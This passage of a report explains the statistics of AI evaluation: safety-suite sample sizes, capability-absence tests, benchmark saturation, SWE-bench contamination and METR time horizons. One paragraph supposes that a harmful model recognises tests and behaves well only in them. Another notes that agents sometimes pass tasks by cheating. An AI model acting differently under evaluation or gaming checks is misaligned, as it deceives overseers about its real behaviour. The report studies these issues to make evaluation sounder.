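Kaur applied the same arithmetic to eight existing suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would produce no failures on AdvBench 59% of the time, and none on the largest suite 12% of the time. Reducing the chance of a clean result to 5% takes 2,995 prompts. For a harm rate of 1%, it takes 299, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

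Comparing two models takes more data. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and another 0.5%, the largest suite has a 59% chance of detecting the difference, and AdvBench has a 23% chance. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model. So when developers announce that a new model is "twice as safe" based on a few hundred prompts, the difference is often due to chance.

The audit covers only the size of the suites, and Kaur assumed the harm rates. Two of the suites do not count harmful answers. The 250 items from XSTest measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

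### Testing for absence

Regulators often want to know whether a dangerous ability is rarer than some threshold. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats this as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator fixes a threshold p₀, runs n independent trials and counts the successes. The evaluator may conclude that the true success rate is below p₀ only if a true rate of p₀ would produce that few successes or fewer with a small probability, usually 5% or less.

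For a threshold of 1%, a model passes with zero successes in 299 trials, or with at most one in 473. The longer test uses more resources but is less likely to fail safe systems. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time, well under the threshold, would fail the shorter test 26% of the time and the longer one 8% of the time.

Evaluators can run fewer trials if they don't fix the number in advance. In the sequential procedure that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio after every trial and stops once it crosses one of two preset limits. When the ability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average.

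Testing for many abilities at once requires more trials. If a model had ten independent dangerous abilities, each exactly at the threshold, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one would be 40%. The simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error by ten, which raises the number of trials for each ability from 299 to 528. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited reports that a capability was absent had too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied.

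The threshold also has to allow for retries. A method that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can recognise a success.

### Certifying an average and certifying a rule

Both of these papers concern rates. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask more generally what a finite number of tests can establish about a whole family of tasks. Their results are encouraging for average performance.

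Suppose m groups of people use a model, and an evaluator wants to know its average error for each group to within ε. If the groups ask entirely different questions, each group needs its own sample, of size proportional to 1/ε². If their questions overlap, the evaluator can draw one sample from a mixture of the groups' questions and reuse it for every group. When a group asks question z with probability p(z) and the mixture contains it with probability q(z), the evaluator weights the result on that question by p(z)/q(z) in the group's average.

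Large weights make the estimate noisy. Wu and colleagues measure this with the χ² divergence, the average of (p(z)/q(z) − 1)² over questions drawn from the mixture. If V is the largest divergence for any group under the best possible mixture, the number of tests needed is on the order of (1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε², where δ is the allowed chance that any estimate is off by more than ε.

If 1,000 groups each ask half the questions in a common pool, all equally often, and the evaluator samples from the whole pool, then every weight is 2 or 0 and the divergence is 1, so the factor 1 + V is at most 2. If no two groups shared a question, the factor would be 1,000. The number of groups still matters through its logarithm. Wu and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this, and that the dependence on V is necessary for a broad class of testing methods. The guarantee holds for any model, however erratic,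 but the evaluator has to know what each group will ask, which developers can usually only guess before release.

Even a billion correct answers may not show that a model gets every case right. There are 10⁴⁰ pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits. One model might add all of them correctly, while another gets a block of 2.5 × 10³⁰ consecutive pairs wrong. If the block's position is random, a billion tests will miss it at least 75% of the time, and both models will then have perfect scores.

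Wu and colleagues prove the general result for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. The result holds even for small circuits, because a circuit can produce the block with just two comparisons, checking whether the input is above one number and below another. For the same reason, it holds even if the evaluator runs more tests than the number of bits needed to describe the circuit. Wu and colleagues expect something similar for transformers but do not prove it, and the theorem does not show that trained models have flaws of this kind.

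A billion clean additions would still put an upper limit of three in a billion on the error rate, which is good enough for anyone who adds random numbers. But mistakes might be concentrated in particular kinds of sums. In some sums, a carry starts in the last column and passes through 19 more, each with digits that add up to nine. Only about one random pair in 2 × 10¹⁹ does this, so a billion random tests would almost certainly include none. A tester who understands addition would try such sums deliberately.

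Knowing a model's structure can help in the same way. Suppose the evaluator knows that a model computes a parity function, which means it outputs whether the number of 1s in some part of its input is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would almost certainly expose a wrong one. Nobody has comparable knowledge of a large language model.

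### Tests that are not independent

These calculations assume independent trials, but people often write test prompts by varying a few templates. If a model handles one version of a request safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so the later versions add less information. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 153 independent prompts, and the upper limit after a clean result would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

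A failure rate also depends on what counts as a trial. Anthropic's 2023 report on its Claude 2 model gave four bad cases among 328 prompts. According to Kaur, the company had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were bad. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that cause trouble, but not the share of answers that are bad, which is closer to what users experience. In nine public reports from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials.

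Testing one answer per prompt can greatly understate how many prompts can produce a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 plainly harmful requests, without tricks to get round their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing its most probable next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

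Some of this rise may come from the automated judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests after 10,000 samples per request. Olmo's much lower figure suggests that the judge made this mistake less often, at least on Olmo's answers.

Sampling millions of answers takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then sampled from this unsafe version. To correct for the change, they weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, if the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten and the original gives it one time in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer.

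With 500 samples, this method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and it generally needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. It requires access to the model's internals. It also works poorly for any failure that the alteration does not make more common, since that failure stays rare in the sample.

### Tests that differ from use

A clean result also puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for cases like those in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a standard measure of shared wording, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. This difference is expected, since the tests are meant to imitate attackers rather than ordinary users. Judging how well they do so would require a large public collection of real attacks, which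 Kaur could not find.

Angell and colleagues found that innocuous changes to the wording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They could still use their estimates for individual requests to predict the average and worst-case risk across requests they had not tested. Their predictions improved on those of Jones and colleagues, who used rougher measures of the risk from each request.

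Finally, the model has to behave the same way in tests as in use. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 5% chance that a harmful model would recognise the tests and behave well in them. A harmful model would then pass at least 5% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of a clean result could never fall below 0.05, however many prompts the evaluator ran. Once the ratio was close to 0.05, the evaluator would learn more from finding out whether the model can tell that it is being tested than from running more prompts.

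## Benchmark scores and why they stop separating the best systems

AI companies usually announce a new model with a bar chart in which it beats its rivals on several benchmarks, as the engineer's guide *Understanding AI Benchmarks* observes. Readers use these charts to judge which system is better and by how much. This has become harder as systems have improved, because the leading ones score nearly the same on many tests, and the tasks they still fail are often faulty.

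### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark consists of a set of tasks, a standard for what counts as a correct answer, and a program or judge that checks the answers. In a multiple-choice test, checking an answer only requires comparing its letter with an answer key. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair software. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before a programmer fixed the problem, then writes its own fix without access to the tests. To pass, the fix must make certain failing tests succeed without breaking tests that already passed.

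*Understanding AI Benchmarks* conjectures that small changes to the model's settings, the harness or the scoring method would reorder the top five on most benchmarks.

Error bars on a score usually cover only the possibility that another set of similar questions might have given a different result. If a model gets a fraction s of n questions right, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% margin of error is about twice that.

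*How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (Buntz, 2025) lists the scores that three companies reported on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of SWE-bench. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, GPT-5.2 scored 80.0% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.2%. Each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The difference between any two scores has a margin of about 5 points, so even the 4.7-point gap between the highest and lowest could be due to chance.

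All three models attempted the same 500 tasks, so evaluators can compare them more precisely task by task. If the top two had different results on only 60 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would shrink to about 3 points, which is still more than the actual difference of 0.9 points. Such calculations don't account for wrong answer keys, leaked answers or a harness that suits one model better than another.

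### Why scores bunch near the ceiling

No model can score above 100%, so as models improve, fewer questions separate them. In Buntz's table, five model versions scored between 87% and 93.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On a much harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, the same five ranged from 25.2% to 41.0%.

Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter much more when scores are high. Suppose the key is wrong for 40 of 1,000 questions. A model that gives the true answer to half the questions will be marked wrong on about 520, and only 40 of those are questions with a wrong key. A model that gives the true answer to 98% will be marked wrong on about 59, so the questions with a wrong key now account for two-thirds of its apparent mistakes. A better model that gives the true answer to 99% will be marked wrong on about 50. It makes half as many real mistakes, but its score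 is only about one percentage point higher.

A perfect model would score 96% on this test, since the answer key is wrong on the other 4% of questions. A score well above that would be suspicious, because a model that matches the key's errors has most likely seen the key.

### How common saturation is

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer reliably separates the best systems. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) require the top models' scores to be statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are alike but low, they call the benchmark stagnant, since a better kind of model may later outscore the rest. Their definition of saturation doesn't require models to match human performance, because a benchmark can still separate models that all do better than people.

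One index of saturation is based on the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark, divided by the standard error of that gap. If the result is R, the index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the top five scores are identical and falls towards 0 as they spread out. A benchmark counts as saturated if its index is at least 0.7. The index measures only how close together the top scores are, so it doesn't distinguish a saturated benchmark from a stagnant one.

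Akhtar and colleagues also use the square root of the number of questions as the effective size, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. This choice can greatly change the index. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 86% on 400 questions. With an effective size of 20, the standard error of the gap is 10.3 points and the index is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. Using the full 400 questions reduces the standard error to 2.3 points and the index to 0.05, which is low.

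They applied the index to 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which major developers had used in their own reports, and recorded 14 properties of each. They found that 29 were saturated, 14 of them very highly. When they repeated the calculation with the full number of questions, the benchmarks ranked in nearly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same band, out of five. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

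A benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old, though this trend was not statistically significant by itself. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula includes the number of questions. A benchmark's citation count made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for age. It also didn't matter whether models chose from a list of answers or wrote their own.

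Benchmarks that experts wrote or selected remained better at separating the best systems than crowdsourced benchmarks of similar age. But crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be older, and Akhtar and colleagues say age may still explain part of the difference.

A study of 60 benchmarks found that hiding the test questions gave no protection against saturation, but only four of the benchmarks were private, which is too few to show much either way. Hidden tests might saturate anyway, because secrecy stops a model from memorising the answers but not from getting better at the task.

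### The SWE-bench audits

Akhtar and colleagues found documented problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks, including wrong answers, ambiguous questions and contamination (test questions or answers in a system's training data). SWE-bench is the best-documented case of how these problems can undermine a leading benchmark.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because many of the original tasks were unfair. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the company kept 500. The benchmark became a standard part of model announcements. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were the cause.

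OpenAI's reviewers examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers looked at each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the review covered only tasks o3 had struggled with, but 82 is still 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, not far above the record.

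The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one particular solution. In one task, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the problem and still fail because it had chosen another name. Other tests checked for work that nobody had asked for. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

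GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django, the software in question, had added this parameter in about version 4.1.

To look for more contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some original fixes, and Gemini 3 Flash recited one task's description and fix from the task's ID number alone. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how much this raised their scores. OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result because a competitor narrowly led the benchmark. However, it published examples that others can check, and its own model was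 among the contaminated ones.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken.

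If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best model, which passed 80.3% of all tasks, must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound task. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept incomplete fixes. Others have an unstated requirement, which a model might guess or meet by remembering the original fix. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, so no simple correction recovers the true figure.

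OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. It also found that AI agents now make faults in benchmarks much easier to find, so better models help people inspect benchmarks even though they also make them obsolete faster.

### Whether a score measures the ability

Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark score measures the ability it is said to measure. Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a saturated benchmark has construct validity, scores near the ceiling may mean that models have mastered the task. If it doesn't, the same scores may hide large differences between models, or weaknesses that they all share.

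*The Evaluation Trap* (Kalaitzidis, 2026) proposes a way to check whether a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure. The evaluator states the claimed ability, identifies the theory behind it, works out what a system would need to have it, and asks whether the test can distinguish such a system from one that takes a simpler route. A benchmark fails if a system without the ability can pass, or if the test cannot identify a system that has it. SWE-bench Verified has both faults, because a model can pass from memory and a competent fix can fail because of how it names a function.

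Kalaitzidis also describes a slower problem that can arise even if no answers leak. Developers optimise their systems for a benchmark, and people gradually start to treat what it measures as the ability itself. "Coding ability" might come to mean closing short, well-described problem reports, even though programmers also have to work out what to build. The scores would then seem valid only because the definition had narrowed to fit them.

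If scores already predict what happens in use, many users don't need a check as strict as the one proposed, or the explicit theory that Jo and Wilson demand. Kalaitzidis partly accepts this, saying that people should reject the method if ordinary benchmarks predict behaviour in unfamiliar conditions just as well. The forecasts by Zhou and colleagues suggest that test results can sometimes support such predictions.

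### Harder questions

When a benchmark saturates, researchers usually write a harder one. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a test of 2,500 questions written by subject experts, after models had passed 90% on MMLU, a popular set of exam questions from many subjects. The new test was meant to be the last academic benchmark of its kind. Its makers chose the questions from about 70,000 submissions, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*.

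They also rejected every question that a leading model could answer at the time (University of Sydney, 2026), so the first scores were low by design. GPT-4o got 2.7%, and the best model, o1, got 8%. This selection may also explain some of the early improvement, since a model that misses a question once may get it right on another try.

Even so, the best score has risen very fast. It was 41.0% in Buntz's December 2025 table and 48.4% in Live Science's report two months later. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both scored 53%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools, so part of the latest jump may come from the setup.

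FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, also stayed hard for only a short time. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored under 10% on its hardest tier. By June, Claude Fable 5 had reached 88% on a revised version of that tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified. Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

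Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Fable was therefore ahead when both models used the same setup, although Astra holds the record at 100%. That record is a better guide to what Astra can do with suitable equipment, but the standard scores are better for comparing the models, since a chart that put 100% next to 79% would mix results from different setups.

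Harder questions help separate the best systems, but recently they have done so for months rather than years. They are also harder to check, because fewer people know the right answers. A new, harder benchmark may therefore have more errors in its answer key than an easy one, and these errors will start to distort scores as soon as models can answer the affected questions correctly.

### Fresh, hidden and more numerous questions

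Benchmark creators can also keep replacing the questions. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates, rotating hidden subsets, and questions that people write to defeat current models. Fresh questions give developers less time to train on them, by accident or otherwise. But scores from different dates are then no longer directly comparable. If a model scores 75% on this year's questions and its predecessor scored 70% on last year's, the higher score may only reflect easier questions.

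OpenAI suggests protecting published questions with a password and adding canary strings, unusual pieces of text that let developers find the files and remove them from training data. These strings work only if every developer filters for them. The company also favours tests that experts write in private. Private questions can make a score more accurate without keeping it low, so this does not really conflict with the finding about hidden test sets.

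Adding questions to a benchmark narrows its margin of error slowly, since halving the margin takes four times as many questions. If two models score 90% and 91%, each would have to answer about 6,600 questions before the gap exceeded the 95% margin of error, unless the evaluator compared their answers question by question. Larger tests also don't solve the problem of faulty questions if the new ones are faulty at the same rate.

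### Scoring consistency

Another way to separate strong models is to test whether they succeed every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) does this with 544 prompts that most people would find easy. In one, the model has to count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

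The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related versions. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of prompts that a model gets right on a single try. A common alternative, pass@4, measures the best a model can do by counting a success if any of four tries is right. The benchmark's stricter measure, family pass⁴, requires the model to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions.

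The top five of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict measure. Across all 18, the gap between the most lenient and strictest family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points, so some models that can do nearly all of these tasks do them very unreliably.

Much of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The strict measure can still be useful because it magnifies small differences near the ceiling. The top five models spanned about 2 points on a single try and 12 on the strict measure, where their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. With only 136 families, however, a gap of less than about 8 points could be due to chance, so the test separates the best of the five from the worst but not necessarily from the runner-up.

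Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and only if people would find such a failure absurd. The results therefore do not measure how often models fail at ordinary simple tasks, which is probably less often. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with it than with text.

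### Joining many tests on one scale

Any single benchmark is informative only over a limited range of ability. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method on 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It resembles item response theory but treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question:

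score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the examples of WeirdML and ARC-AGI (an ancestor of ARC-AGI-3), which both have a difficulty of 145.4. The first three rows below are Epoch AI's figures, and the last two follow from the same formula.

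| Model's capability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 165 | 83% | 98% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

Raising a system's capability from 145 to 150 adds 24 percentage points to its ARC-AGI score, while raising it from 165 to 170 adds about one. Estimating capability from a score also becomes less reliable near the ceiling. Scores of 49% and 51% imply capabilities only 0.4 points apart, but scores of 97% and 99% imply capabilities more than 5 points apart. A few errors in the answer key could easily account for the difference between 97% and 99%.

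The formula can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has a difficulty of 155, and both have a slope of 0.1. A model that scores 90% on the easy one has a capability of 130 + ln(0.9/0.1)/0.1, or about 152. A model that scores 40% on the hard one has a capability of 155 + ln(0.4/0.6)/0.1, or about 151, so the two are nearly equal. The difficulties come from the scores of other models that were tested on both benchmarks, and in practice a computer estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together.

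Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a range that should contain its true value with 90% probability. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, so one with only near-perfect scores is left out.

The scale has no maximum, so it is useful for tracking progress after individual benchmarks saturate. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. The index is worse at ranking systems with similar scores. Epoch AI placed Claude Opus 4.5 between 146.6 and 152.6 and o3-pro between 146.9 and 153.7, so either could have been more capable. The index also depends on hard tests. If every benchmark in the collection were near its ceiling, all the curves would be flat and the ranges would widen.

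The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is not true. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude models did better than the formula predicted. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, they did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that a highly specialised model may have a low index despite being very capable in its field, so a buyer who needs a model for one kind of work should look at tests of that work.

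The simple curve also runs from 0% to 100%, although guessing can raise the lowest likely score and errors in the answer key can reduce the highest. Ho and colleagues think the curve probably overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. If developers have optimised for certain benchmarks, the index will overestimate their models' abilities. Epoch AI runs some tests itself to reduce the effect of companies publishing only their best results, but this does not remove contamination.

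The distances between models are more disputed. Epoch AI says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A forum post, *General capability*, objects that the modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. In the index's favour, Ho and colleagues found that it closely tracks the logarithm of a system's time horizon, the length of task the system can complete.

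The objection still seems right, because one could stretch the upper part of the scale, adjust each benchmark's curve to match, and predict exactly the same scores. The data are therefore better evidence of which model is ahead than of how far ahead it is. This matters most when people use the index to argue that progress has sped up, because steps that are equal on one version of the scale could grow on another.

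## Measuring agents by the length of task they finish

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, measures the ability of AI agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. Agents are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by running commands and reacting to the results. A five-point gain on the Epoch index, by contrast, has no obvious meaning for someone deciding how much work to give an AI system.

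METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a system completes at a stated success rate. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The system itself may take less time, since it is usually several times faster than a person on tasks it can do.

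### From human hours to a curve

For most of 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes a task that takes programmers about eight hours, in which they speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by rewriting parts of it for graphics chips. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.

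METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group measures how long tasks take people. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and asks them to work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of two hours and eight hours give a length of four hours. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates its length.

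To test a model, METR first chooses a harness by trying the model on a small, separate set of tasks. The agent then attempts every task in the main suite, usually six or eight times. Programs and human reviewers look for attempts that passed by cheating, which METR normally counts as failures. METR then fits this curve to the passes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns a number into a probability, as it does in item response theory. A computer finds the h and β that make the observed results most probable. The tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. Each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of sixteen counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

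The chance of success is 50% when t equals h. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated time horizons of about 12 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. The first is 10.3 times the second, so 4^(1/β) = 10.3 and β = ln 4 / ln 10.3, or about 0.6. On a 40-hour task, t/h is 3.33 and 3.33^0.6 is 2.06, so the curve implies a success rate of 1/(1 + 2.06), or 33%. The suite has no task longer than 30 hours to test that figure, which comes from extending a curve whose shape depends mostly on much shorter tasks.

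A model can succeed every time on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes using its first task suite. On tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How the choice of tasks affects the trend

The measure became famous because it puts very different models on one chart. By Lee's account, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, could do tasks of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes, o1 40 minutes and GPT-5 about three hours. METR found in its first paper that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

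In January 2026 METR revised the suite. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing or a task was easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of them. The new suite raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered the estimate for a version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

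METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because METR had changed the tasks. Its estimate of the trend since 2019 did not change, partly because it had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and acknowledges it has no rigid rule for selecting them. The chart is therefore strong evidence of rapid growth over several years, but weaker evidence that growth has recently sped up.

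Human time is also an uneven guide to how difficult a task is for agents. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 systems on the 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the agents hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere the relationship was close to linear. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour ones, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a steady rate would seem to speed up as its time horizon rose from 2 to 30 minutes, then slow down.

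### How much the analysis matters

In March 2026 METR published a study of how much its estimates depend on its choice of methods. It had just corrected a penalty in the fitting procedure that made every curve too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The study concentrated on Opus 4.6 because that model was closest to the limit of the task suite, and its estimate was therefore the most sensitive to the method.

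| Method | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counts as a success | About 9 h |
| All models share one slope | About 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

The second row shows that, with the standard curve, a better record can produce a shorter 50% horizon. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when models occasionally fail them, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR replaced these failures with successes, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell and its 80% horizon rose to over two hours. The steeper curve predicts about 20% success on a 40-hour task instead of 33%, and no task in the suite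 can show which estimate is right.

Other data also suggest that the standard curve is too shallow. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical forum post from April 2026, reports a 94% success rate for Opus 4.6 on tasks of 16 minutes to 1.1 hours. The standard curve implies 81% to 91% at those lengths, so the model was probably more reliable on these tasks than its 80% horizon suggests.

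METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the results. The estimates for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. To compare the methods, METR repeatedly left out one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the others and predicted the missing results. The version that gave all models the same slope predicted best, which is a reason to prefer its estimate of 8 hours 20 minutes to the official 12 hours.

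About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% horizons by less than 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of the drop came from a set of five public machine learning tasks called RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised these five. Opus 4.6 also did well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR therefore suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

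Errors in the human times are harder to assess. METR calculated that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks in the suite are mostly overestimated, because a ten-hour task that a researcher puts at 25 hours is counted among them. A model that passes these tasks is therefore credited with completing longer tasks than it did.

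To estimate the effect, METR added further random errors to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and projected the trend back to a suite with no errors. This lowered the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%. But the projection is very uncertain, because adding a similar amount of error sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. For the leading models, METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

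Every figure in the table still lies inside the official 95% interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR calculates such intervals by randomly resampling the suite's task families, tasks and attempts, so that some appear several times and others not at all, and refitting the curve each time. It considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, ahead of any choice about the analysis. Even these wide intervals may be too narrow for claims about software work in general, because resampling cannot add kinds of work that the suite lacks.

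### Running out of long tasks

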